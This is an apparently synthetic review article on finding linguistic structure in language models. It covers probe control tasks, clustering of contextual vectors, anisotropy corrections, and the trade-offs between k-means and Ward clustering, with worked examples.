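# Finding linguistic structure in language models by clustering and word-embedding analysis

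## Trained probes and the reasons to look for alternatives

A language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. The text has no grammatical labels, yet the trained model produces grammatical sentences. Since the late 1980s, researchers have studied what such networks store about nouns, verbs, phrases and meanings. A model represents each word it processes as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so researchers can examine which words have similar vectors and whether those similarities match linguistic categories.

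Researchers usually look for linguistic structure in a model's vectors by training a separate, much smaller classifier on them, called a probe. Two other approaches don't use a probe. Clustering groups vectors that are close together, and researchers then look for what the members of each group have in common. The analysis of static word embeddings examines the fixed vector that each word has before the model takes context into account. The case for both approaches rests largely on the problems with probes.

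### From tokens to contextual vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token in the model's vocabulary has a number that identifies its row in the token embedding table. That row is a list of numbers called the token's static embedding, and it is the same in every sentence. For example, "love" has the same static embedding in "they love music" and "their love faded", although it is a verb in the first and a noun in the second.

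The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a dozen in a small model and many dozens in a large one. Each layer makes two additions to the vector at every position. An attention step weighs the other tokens by their relevance to this one and adds a mixture of information from their vectors. A small feed-forward network, which handles each position separately, then adds its own output. If $h_i^0$ is the static embedding of token $i$, layer $\ell$ computes roughly

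$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell},$$

where $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention brings in from other positions and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the feed-forward output. (Normalisation and the encoding of word order vary between models.) After one layer the two vectors for "love" already differ, because "they" has fed into one and "their" into the other. From there on they are contextual vectors. At the top of the stack the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

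In models that fill in blanks, such as Google's BERT from 2018, attention uses the words both before and after a given word. Models that generate text can't use later words, so their vector for "love" cannot reflect the word that follows.

### How a probe works

Suppose the question is whether a model's vectors distinguish parts of speech. The researcher takes a corpus in which human annotators have tagged every word, such as the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with 45 tags. The model reads each sentence with its weights frozen, and the researcher saves the vector $h$ of each word at one chosen layer. The simplest probe is linear:

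$$p(\text{tag} \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b).$$

The matrix $A$ has one row per tag. Multiplying a row by the vector gives that tag a score, and the softmax function turns the 45 scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only $A$ and $b$, until the correct tags get high probabilities. The researcher then counts how many tags the probe predicts correctly on sentences held back from training.

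*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) did this with ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the spread of transformers but also produces contextual vectors. The linear probe tagged 97.2 percent of words correctly on ELMo's first contextual layer.

Whether that score is high depends on what it is compared with, as *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov's 2022 review of the method, explains using a made-up score of 87.8. Hewitt and Liang replaced ELMo's contextual layers with untrained ones, and the probe still reached 96.3 percent. What ELMo had learned about using context therefore added less than one point.

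### Control tasks

Part of the explanation is that a probe can do well without any grammar in the vectors. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a classifier that learns to match the vector for "walk" with the tag "verb", like an entry in a word list. Most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can tag most of them correctly by memorizing such a list. The problem gets worse as probes become more flexible. If the vectors lose no information about the input, a large enough classifier with enough examples can learn any task from them, and its accuracy then reflects the classifier rather than the vectors.

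Hewitt and Liang gave the first systematic answer. For each word in the vocabulary, they drew one tag at random, in proportion to how often the tags occur, and relabelled the whole corpus with these tags. Every occurrence of "dog" might be labelled a preposition, for example. The labels in this control task have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

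| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score about the same in the first column. The control column shows that the large probes can memorise almost any labels, and that even the linear probe memorised a good deal. On the harder task of finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, the probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random labels (93.0 percent) than on the real ones (92.3 percent). Dropout, the usual way of restraining a probe, did little to improve the selectivity of these networks. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units improved it much more.

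Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the model. Tagging accuracy is 96.6 percent on ELMo's second layer, slightly below the first layer's 97.2 percent and only slightly above the untrained network's. But the linear probe's selectivity is highest on the second layer, at 31.4 points, compared with 26.0 on the first and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, and that a probe on the second has to rely more on something like actual part of speech.

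*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks are unlike language because they make a word such as "love" always a noun or always a verb, so the ideal solver would only memorise. This objection reflects a disagreement about what a probe is for, with sensible aims on both sides. If the aim is to estimate how much information a vector holds about a property, the strongest probe gives the best estimate, which is the position Belinkov reports from the same paper. If the aim is to find out how accessible that information is, a weak probe is better.

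Experimental results also cast doubt on control tasks as a measure of selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompt to have a language model do the tagging task. The method scored 74.48 percent on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but the study's other tests ranked it as the most selective. The paper explains that control accuracy need not come from the probe alone, because the representations themselves may help with arbitrary word-to-label pairings.

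Despite all this, control tasks remain a working standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for probes, and researchers now adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe on a model's written-out reasoning could score well by detecting how early in the chain a vector came from. One control therefore gave all vectors at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position. Against the shuffled labels, all 50 probes at the layers the study focused on had positive selectivity.

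### Decodable information and used information

A probe that passes its controls shows that the vectors contain some information, but the model may not use it. Belinkov calls this disconnect a main limitation of the method, because the probe and the model are trained separately and the model's own task plays no part in the experiment once the vectors are saved. He describes work with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained models on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' vectors, even though it was useless for the task.

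A property can be easy to decode from a vector without making up much of it. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual probe, using linear regression to predict the vectors from known features. They then removed one group of features at a time and measured how much worse the prediction became. In wav2vec2, a speech model, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with only 70.3 percent, but phonetic features explained more of the vectors than speaker identity did. In BERT, lexical features contributed more than syntactic ones, but syntactic features still improved the prediction when lexical features were already included, so BERT's syntactic information is more than a by-product of word identity. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that such rankings depend partly on how rich each feature set is.

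An example from outside linguistics suggests how large the gap can be between what a model's vectors contain and what the model uses. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used fifty labelled questions to compute a direction, the average difference between a model's vectors for right and wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, choosing answers by this direction gave 72 to 81 percent accuracy across five models, compared with 29 to 40 percent for choosing the answer the model rated most probable. The direction may partly capture how right answers on this test tend to be phrased, since a direction computed from ordinary factual questions did not transfer to it. Even so, the vectors contained usable information that the models' probabilities mostly did not reflect.

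### Do syntax probes predict grammatical behaviour?

If probes measure the syntax a model uses, models with higher probe scores should make fewer grammatical mistakes. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open models with 14 million to 8 billion parameters. They list 21 models that generate text from left to right, seven that read in both directions and four that combine the two designs.

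The probes looked for dependency trees, diagrams that link each word to the word it depends on, as a verb's subject depends on the verb. The best known of them, the structural probe, learns a matrix $B$ such that

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx \text{number of links between words } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the tree.}$$

An algorithm uses these distances to build the shortest tree that connects all the words, and the score is the share of reference links that the tree recovers. A second probe was a constrained variant of the first, and a third picked out each word's head directly. All three were linear. Before training them, the team subtracted each word's static embedding from its contextual vector to reduce the influence of word meaning.

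They measured behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 sets with 1,000 sentence pairs each. The sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical point, such as "donate" versus "donates" after "The guests who conceal every waiter". The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

Across the 32 models, the structural probe's score explained about 5 percent of the variation in BLiMP accuracy (adjusted R² of 0.049, p = 0.117). The constrained variant explained 3.5 percent, and the head-finding probe explained none. When Agarwal and colleagues tested the 13 grammatical phenomena separately, only anaphor agreement, the matching of words like "herself" to their nouns, showed a significant relation. Subject–verb agreement, where one would most expect a tree to matter, showed none. They distrust even the anaphor result. A control probe, trained without syntax to recover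 distances between static GloVe word vectors, significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, so one significant result among many phenomena is weak evidence.

A regression over 32 models has limited power to detect a relationship, particularly when most of them score well on the benchmark and leave little variation to explain. The comparison within models is stronger evidence. In four difficult sets, Agarwal and colleagues checked whether the structural probe had found the one link that determines the grammatical choice, such as the link between subject and verb. In three of the four, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40 to 60 percent of sentences, about as often as two coin flips would match. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with reliably higher probe scores on the sentences they got right.

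The cause is still unclear. The models may not rely on the trees that the probes extract, or the probes may extract them badly. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, give some support to the second possibility. They found that structural probes favour links between neighbouring words. A distance of three words between subject and verb cut accuracy by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and other nouns in the sentence interfered. The hard agreement sets in BLiMP contain such distracting nouns. The probes still recovered syntactic links far better than distances between the raw vectors did. But probe scores currently look like a weak measure of a model's grammatical competence, and Agarwal and colleagues recommend testing behaviour directly. Their evidence covers only English and linear probes, on models that are small by current standards.

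### Predictive and descriptive analysis

Probes are also limited to the categories in their training labels, and better controls don't change this. A probe trained on the tag "number" measures how well the vectors separate numbers from other words, but it can't show that the model treats small numbers differently from large ones. *Asking without Telling* (Michael, Botha and Tenney, 2020) found this distinction in ELMo and BERT using latent subclass learning, a hybrid of probing and clustering.

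Michael and colleagues call probing a predictive analysis because it tests whether a given label can be predicted from the vectors. A descriptive analysis, typically clustering or visualisation, describes how the vectors are arranged and uses labels, if at all, only to interpret the arrangement.

The descriptive approach is the older of the two. In 1992 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM published the method now called Brown clustering. It starts with each word in its own class and repeatedly merges the two classes whose union loses the least information about which class follows which. Using only counts of adjacent words, it produced recognisable groups such as the days of the week. Others were already clustering the activations inside neural networks. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained a small network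 on strings from an artificial grammar. Cluster analysis of its hidden layer showed that the activation patterns encoded the path taken through the grammar so far.

In the best-known early case, *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a recurrent network to predict the next word in simple two- and three-word sentences. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and carries its hidden state forward. Each input word was a vector with a single 1 in its own slot, so no two words resembled each other at the start, and the network could learn word categories only from word order. Hierarchical clustering of the hidden states separated nouns from verbs, and within them groups such as animate nouns and transitive verbs.

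Success of this kind is strong evidence. Nobody trained anything to find nouns, so if nouns fall together, the distinction must be prominent in the vectors. Belinkov describes such methods as probes without parameters, and the worry that the probe has learned the task falls away with the parameters. (The border is loose: Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, file clustering under probing, since both relate a model's input to its internal representations.)

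Failing to find a category by clustering is much weaker evidence than finding one. Clusters follow whatever varies most in the vectors, and Michael and colleagues note that this tends to be lexical features or word sense. A model could encode grammatical number well in a few dimensions that a probe would find easily but clustering would miss. Like probing, clustering can also confuse word identity with grammatical category, and the problem may be worse because occurrences of the same word tend to lie close together whatever their role. Zhou and Srikumar (2023) add in *METAPROBE* that a pattern found without a target task has no established connection to performance on any task. Their earlier DirectProbe helps to close this gap by clustering labelled examples. Finally, the model may not use the information that separates the clusters, just as it may not use a label that a probe can decode.

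Static embeddings can be studied with both kinds of analysis. The first studies that Belinkov counts as probing, from 2015, trained classifiers on static word embeddings. Choudhary, Chatterjee and Saha (2022), in *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models*, report that such work found linguistic concepts in the embeddings to varying degrees. The descriptive version lists a word's nearest neighbours or looks for directions that separate groups of words. It is quick because it needs no sentences and no run of the model, and any structure it finds in a token embedding table is present before the first layer computes anything. However, the table has only one vector for "love", so it cannot separate the noun from the verb, and the layers above have to do so.

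## Preparing the vectors and clustering them

Clustering needs no labelled examples, but it depends on the researcher's decisions. The researcher chooses a corpus to run through the model, a layer to take vectors from, a rule for which words to keep and a way to combine the vectors for the pieces of a split word. They then decide whether and how to rescale the vectors, and choose a distance measure, an algorithm and a number of clusters. Published studies differ on nearly all of these choices, and each can change which words are grouped together.

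### Corpus and layer

Clusters depend on the corpus as well as the model. Berger (2020), in *Visually Analyzing Contextualized Embeddings*, ran BERT over a book about Scottish cathedrals and abbeys. People exploring the clusters found religious words, such as "church" and "chapel", and words for parts of buildings. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, used 250,000 random sentences, about five million tokens, from a collection of 2018 news. Annotators then named the clusters, which include baseball players and soccer players. Both studies used a 12-layer version of BERT. A category that rarely appears in the corpus has too few vectors to form a cluster, so a missing cluster may only mean that the text was about something else.

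Researchers usually cluster each layer separately. Clustering the static embeddings at the bottom of the model can only group words, not their individual uses. In BERT, Dalvi and colleagues found mostly shallow lexical groups in the lower layers and meaning-based groups in the higher ones.

Many studies use vectors from only the last layer. *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) does so because earlier work found these vectors the most closely aligned with the model's task. This argument is strongest for a model that has been fine-tuned, meaning given extra training on one task. *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2024) found that many more clusters in BERT's upper layers matched grammatical categories after the model was fine-tuned on grammatical tagging. For a model without fine-tuning, it's safer to cluster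 several layers than to assume that the last one is the most informative.

### Word filters and word pieces

Without a filter, a few common words can make up much of the data. "The" accounts for roughly one English word in twenty, so a five-million-token sample contains some 250,000 vectors for it. Dalvi and colleagues discarded words that occurred only once, words that occurred more than ten times, and closed-class words such as prepositions. This left about 210,000 tokens, or 4 percent of the sample. They did this mainly to save memory, but it also limited the clusters they could find. Words that occur two to ten times in five million are uncommon, so the filter probably favours names and numbers, and it rules out any cluster of prepositions.

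A gentler filter caps the number of occurrences of each word, so common words stay in the data but can't dominate it. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025), the clustering baseline drops words with fewer than five occurrences and samples up to 20 occurrences of each remaining word.

Hawasly and colleagues tested how filtering words by frequency changed the clusters from layer 20 of Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model from Meta. They removed every word that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times, which halved the data. They counted a cluster as matching a part-of-speech tag when at least 95 percent of its words had that tag. With the filter, the share of clusters that matched a tag fell from 27.5 to 22.2 percent, and the number of tags with at least one matching cluster fell from 25 to 13 out of 45.

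They take this as evidence that clustering needs more data. But the filter removed very frequent words rather than a random half of the corpus. Determiners and prepositions are largely very frequent words, so those tags would lose most of their members however much data remained. A comparison with a random half of the corpus would show whether the cause is the smaller amount of data or the loss of frequent words.

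When a word is split into pieces, each piece has its own vector. Dalvi and colleagues average these vectors, while Berger keeps only the last one. In a model that reads left to right, only the last piece's vector can reflect the whole word, so an average mixes in vectors based on only part of it. But the last piece is often a suffix, which might make words with the same ending cluster together. The choice matters most for rare words, since common ones are often a single token.

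### The narrow cone

Contextual vectors tend to crowd into a narrow cone that points away from the origin, a property known as anisotropy. Its usual measure is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen tokens. For two vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert} = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and two at right angles have a cosine of 0. If the vectors were spread evenly in all directions, the average cosine over random pairs would be close to 0.

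One large shared coordinate is enough to produce a cone. The vectors $(10,1,0)$ and $(10,0,1)$ have a dot product of 100 and each has length $\sqrt{101}$, so their cosine similarity is $100/101$, or about 0.99. Without the first coordinate, they become $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and their cosine similarity is 0. If every word in the corpus has a 10 in that position, the coordinate makes all the words look similar without helping to distinguish them.

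Euclidean distance handles this case well. The two vectors are $\sqrt{2}$ apart with or without the first coordinate, because its values are equal and cancel. But if that coordinate were 10 for one word and 30 for the other, the difference of 20 would dominate the distance. K-means and Ward clustering both rely on Euclidean distance, so this problem affects them too.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much each dimension contributes to anisotropy in four transformers with 768 dimensions each. They averaged each dimension's term in the cosine similarity sum over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text.

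| Model and layer | Average cosine of random pairs | Share from the largest dimension (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | over 99 |

The static embeddings word2vec and GloVe had an average similarity of only 0.10 to 0.13, and no dimension contributed more than 11 percent of that. In the transformers, the cone comes from a few dominant dimensions, which Timkey and van Schijndel call rogue dimensions. With the top five removed, average similarity was at most 0.25 in every layer of every model.

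A dominant dimension could still be harmless if it only added a constant to every similarity. One way to check is to remove it and measure how well the new similarities predict the old ones. In BERT's layer 11, the similarities from the other 767 dimensions explained under 5 percent of the variation in the original similarities, so most judgements about which tokens were close had depended on the removed dimension.

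They repeated the test with Euclidean distance, removing the dimensions with the highest variance. In BERT's layer 11, distances computed from the remaining dimensions explained 43 percent of the original variation, much more than with cosine. In the last layer, whose clusters Dalvi and colleagues annotated, they explained 99 percent, so a single rogue dimension probably didn't distort those clusters. The results for GPT-2 were much worse. In its ninth layer, after three dimensions were removed, the distances explained only 0.2 percent of the variation.

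The dominant dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of tokens in first position had an average similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for tokens elsewhere. Clustering such vectors may produce a neat group of sentence-initial words that has little to do with grammar.

Setting these dimensions to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the model's predictions, though the mismatch was milder in BERT. But *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which outlier dimensions in the last layer helped models predict frequent tokens.

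### Anisotropy in current models

The effect is more extreme in larger models, where a few fixed dimensions take enormous values, called massive activations, at a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces these back to the outlier dimensions of BERT-sized models. The affected tokens are typically attention sinks, which receive large attention weights from other positions regardless of their own content. The marker that opens the input is a common example. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found massive activations at this marker in OpenAI's GPT OSS models, even though these models give each attention head another way to discard unneeded attention. It's therefore sensible to leave the marker out of the data and check whether the first word also behaves oddly.

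Massive activations also emerge abruptly within one layer and then make the representations less diverse, according to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026). Clusters from just below that layer may therefore look quite different from clusters just above it.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurements, covering 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and SmolLM3 from 2025. At the layer where each model mixed its languages most, random pairs of vectors had average cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.99.

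They also counted how many principal components were needed to account for 98 percent of the variance. The first principal component is the direction in which the vectors vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation. In all the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and every BLOOM model above a billion parameters, two components were enough, although the vectors had between 1,024 and 5,120 dimensions. The procedure always kept at least two components, so one might have been enough. OPT-6.7B also had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, but it needed 3,477 components out of 4,096. A high average cosine similarity is therefore not enough to tell whether the vectors merely share an offset, as OPT's appear to, or also vary mainly in a couple of directions.

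Clustering by Euclidean distance is a problem only in the second case. The average squared distance between two vectors is proportional to the vectors' total variance, so in those layers of Qwen3 two directions account for about 98 percent of that distance. K-means on the raw vectors would group the words almost entirely by those two directions, which may reflect little more than a few tokens with massive activations.

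The information of interest can easily lie outside the top principal components. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify which of ten languages a vector came from. The probes did no better than chance on the top two components, but reached 96 to 99 percent accuracy on all the others together. Reducing the vectors to these top components before clustering, a common way to save time, would have discarded the information about language.

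Other measurements vary. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports average similarities of at least 0.74, 0.84 and 0.94 in three models of program code. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) found only about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models, but 0.8 in Pythia. That study compared the final tokens of different prompts, so it left out the opening tokens, where the largest values tend to occur.

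The pattern across layers also differs between studies. Holmström and colleagues mostly saw a long plateau followed by a sharp drop in the last two layers, whereas similarity in the Llama models of *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) mostly rose towards the end. You can't assume a typical value for a new model. Holmström and colleagues recommend reporting the average cosine and the number of components, which are both quick to compute, alongside any geometric result.

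### Centring, standardising and normalising

The simplest correction is centring, which subtracts the average vector $\mu$ of the whole sample from every vector. It removes a shared offset like the 10 in the example above. Centring improves cosine similarities but does not change k-means or Ward clustering on raw vectors, because subtracting the same vector from every point leaves the distances between them unchanged.

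Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$z_i = \frac{x_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Every dimension then has the same variance, so none can dominate. This does change the clusters found with Euclidean distance, but dimensions with little real information now count as much as the rest. A third option is to centre the vectors and remove their top few principal components.

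Timkey and van Schijndel measured how well cosine similarities between words matched human ratings in four datasets after each correction. Standardising was the most reliable, improving the match in every layer except BERT's early ones. Centring alone failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also vary a great deal. Deleting components generally helped, but the benefit depended on how many were deleted. For RoBERTa's last layer, deleting one component worked better than deleting seven.

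After the vectors were standardised, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle ones. Earlier reports that the last layers lose word meaning may therefore have been artefacts of rogue dimensions.

Normalising divides each vector by its length. For vectors of length 1,

$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos(u,v),$$

so Euclidean distance and cosine similarity rank all pairs identically, and ordinary k-means can be used to cluster by direction. The order of the steps matters. Normalising $(10,1,0)$ and $(10,0,1)$ without centring shrinks the distance between them from 1.41 to 0.14, because the shared coordinate uses up nearly all the length. Centring should come first.

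A vector's length can carry information. Klubička and Kelleher (2022), in *Probing with Noise*, replaced either the direction or the length of sentence vectors with random values and retrained a probe each time. With only the lengths of GloVe vectors left, the probe predicted sentence length slightly better than chance (0.548, where chance is 0.5). The full vectors scored 0.948, and randomising their lengths reduced that only to 0.938. BERT's vector lengths held some information about whether words were out of place in a sentence. For most questions about word categories, normalising vector lengths probably loses little information.

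None of these corrections should spread the vectors perfectly evenly. In *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers*, Mickus and Attieh (2024) argue that isotropy, an equal spread in every direction, is incompatible with clusters because it requires large distances between all points, while clusters require small distances within groups. When they adjusted word and sentence vectors to suit a classifier, the clusters became tighter and isotropy fell, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98.

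Their strict claim is too strong, since four tight clusters at the corners of a square have equal variance in both directions. But the centres of K clusters span at most K − 1 dimensions, so 50 tight clusters can't fill a 768-dimensional space. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) also cites evidence that more isotropy doesn't necessarily improve clustering. A correction is worthwhile if a few uninformative dimensions dominated the distances, and it should be judged by the resulting clusters.

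### K-means and Ward clustering

K-means looks for K centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ that make the total squared distance from each vector to the centre of its cluster as small as possible:

$$J = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{x \in C_k} \lVert x - \mu_k \rVert^2.$$

The algorithm assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

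Suppose the data are the numbers 1, 2, 6, 7 and 20, with K = 2 and starting centres at 1 and 7. The first assignment gives {1, 2} and {6, 7, 20}, whose averages are 1.5 and 11, and J is 122.5. Since 6 is closer to 1.5 than to 11, it switches clusters. This gives {1, 2, 6} and {7, 20}, whose averages are 3 and 13.5, and J falls to 98.5. Then 7 joins the first cluster because it is closer to 3 than to 13.5. The algorithm ends with {1, 2, 6, 7} and {20}, where J is 26.

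On larger data the result can depend on the starting centres, so researchers run the algorithm several times and keep the run with the lowest J. Hawasly and colleagues used ten starts. Berger also required the starting vectors to come from different words, which prevents several centres from starting at vectors of the same frequent word.

Ward clustering works from the bottom up. Every vector starts as its own cluster, and each step merges the two clusters A and B whose union adds least to the same total J:

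$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\, \lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert^2.$$

For the same five numbers the merges are as follows.

| Merge | Cost | Clusters left | Total J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 with 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 6 with 7 | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| {1, 2} with {6, 7} | 25 | 2 | 26 |
| {1, 2, 6, 7} with 20 | 204.8 | 1 | 230.8 |

The last merge, for example, increases the within-cluster sum of squares by $\frac{4 \times 1}{5} \times (4 - 20)^2 = 204.8$. Stopping with two clusters gives the same answer as k-means. The outlier gets its own cluster, although the obvious structure is two close pairs and a stray point. Squaring gives distant points a very large effect on the sum, so a few tokens with massive activations can use up clusters in the same way.

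Ward clustering and k-means generally produce different clusters on real data. Ward clustering never undoes a merge, while k-means can move a vector to another cluster at any step. K-means also works best for round clusters of similar size, which linguistic categories rarely are. *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026) examined this problem in speech, where the task is to find recurring words in recordings without transcripts. A few words are very common and most are rare, but k-means produced clusters of similar size. Bottom-up clustering recovered the set of distinct words better in three languages. In text, k-means probably splits large categories into several clusters and merges small ones.

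### Memory and the comparison of algorithms

Bottom-up methods need a lot of memory and computation. To choose which clusters to merge, the usual implementation of Ward clustering stores a distance for every pair of vectors, and N vectors form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. For 200,000 vectors that's 20 billion numbers, or 160 gigabytes at eight bytes each, before any working copies. Dalvi and colleagues put the requirement at about 400 gigabytes for the same number of vectors. Doubling the number of vectors quadruples the memory needed. A program could recompute distances from the cluster averages instead of storing them, but it would still have to compare a very large number of pairs.

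K-means stores only the vectors and the centres, so its memory grows in proportion to N. On vectors from a Qwen model, Yu and colleagues measured 229 gigabytes for hierarchical clustering at 200,000 vectors, after which it failed. K-means handled 500,000 with 17.5 gigabytes in about seven minutes. (Their own method, vector quantization, learns a fixed set of representative vectors and needed 2.5.)

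Hawasly and colleagues tested whether k-means, which needs less computation than Ward clustering, produces worse clusters. They also tested a compromise called the leaders algorithm, which goes through the data once and attaches each vector to an earlier one if the two are within a set distance. It then averages the vectors in each group and applies Ward clustering to the averages.

All three algorithms produced 600 clusters from BERT models fine-tuned on part-of-speech tags, on the syntactic categories of a formalism called CCG, or on semantic tags. The table shows the part-of-speech results for the last layer, using the 95 percent rule to define a match. Each algorithm could use up to 500 gigabytes. The figures for resource use are averages over the top three layers.

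| Algorithm | Vectors | Clusters matching a tag (%) | Tags found (%) | Processor time (hours) | Memory (GB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ward | 245,000 | 47.8 | 60.0 | 13.8 | 450 |
| Leaders, then Ward | 906,000 | 62.0 | 71.1 | 14.2 | 421 |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3 | 75.5 | 9.0 | 14 |

Some of the advantage of k-means comes from the extra data. On the same 245,000 vectors, k-means matched 60.2 percent of clusters and found the same share of tags as Ward clustering did. The additional vectors raised these two figures by 8 and 15 points, respectively. K-means also did better than Ward clustering on equal data for the other two kinds of label, though for CCG it led by only 3 points in clusters matched and 1 point in categories found.

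With all the data, the leaders algorithm matched more clusters to CCG categories than k-means did in layers 10 and 11. Hawasly and colleagues suggest that bottom-up merging suits hierarchical categories. The two algorithms were practically equal on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model.

These results make k-means a reasonable default for large data, with some reservations. Fine-tuning had already arranged the vectors around the labels used for scoring, so the test was easier than discovering unknown categories. The score may also favour medium-sized clusters, since a cluster needed more than five different words to count. Ward clustering made more small clusters than k-means did.

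Later evidence on models without fine-tuning is mixed. Yu and colleagues had language models rank the clusters that three methods produced for Llama-2. K-means came first by a wide margin on news articles but last on film reviews. For program code, *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) chose k-means because hierarchical clustering could handle only small subsets of the data, but acknowledged that k-means may miss clusters with irregular boundaries. If a sample of 100,000 vectors is enough for the question, Ward clustering is computationally feasible and gives a full hierarchy. Another option is deep clustering, which learns a transformation of the vectors while grouping them.

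### Choosing the number of clusters

K-means needs K in advance, and it returns K clusters even when the data contain no groups. Two standard criteria are meant to help choose K. The elbow method plots J against K and picks the point after which adding clusters reduces J much less. For the five numbers above, J falls from 230.8 with one cluster to 26 with two and 1 with three, so the bend is at two.

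The silhouette method compares a point's average distance $a$ to the rest of its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other cluster:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}.$$

A value near 1 means that the point sits well inside its cluster. By convention, a point alone in its cluster gets 0. The five values average 0.61 with two clusters and 0.64 with three, so the silhouette method selects three by a small margin. The criteria give different answers even on a dataset of five points. Neither answer is wrong, because the data can be described as two pairs and an outlier or as one group and an outlier.

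Language has many such levels. Verbs divide into tenses, and numbers into percentages and sums of money, so no single K is correct. Dalvi and colleagues tried both criteria on BERT and found neither reliable. Instead, they set K to 1,000 based on cluster sizes, aiming for few clusters with more than 1,000 tokens, which would probably mix categories, and few with under five different words, which would be fragments. Hawasly and colleagues chose 600, the lower end of a range that had worked in the earlier study. Berger used 50 for 75,000 to 250,000 vectors, and the clustering baseline in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery* used 400.

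Another approach is to set a maximum distance for merging clusters instead of choosing the number of clusters in advance. *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) does this to group word uses into senses and concepts. The approach suits data where the number of groups varies from word to word, but the researcher still has to choose the distance.

The choice of K also affects any later comparison with linguistic categories. A larger K gives smaller clusters, which are almost automatically purer, and a cluster with only one vector is always perfectly pure. With 600 clusters and 45 part-of-speech tags, a high share of clusters can match a tag even if nouns are scattered over a hundred of them. A study should report results for several values of K. With Ward clustering this takes almost no extra computation, since one tree contains the clusters for every K, while k-means has to run again each time.

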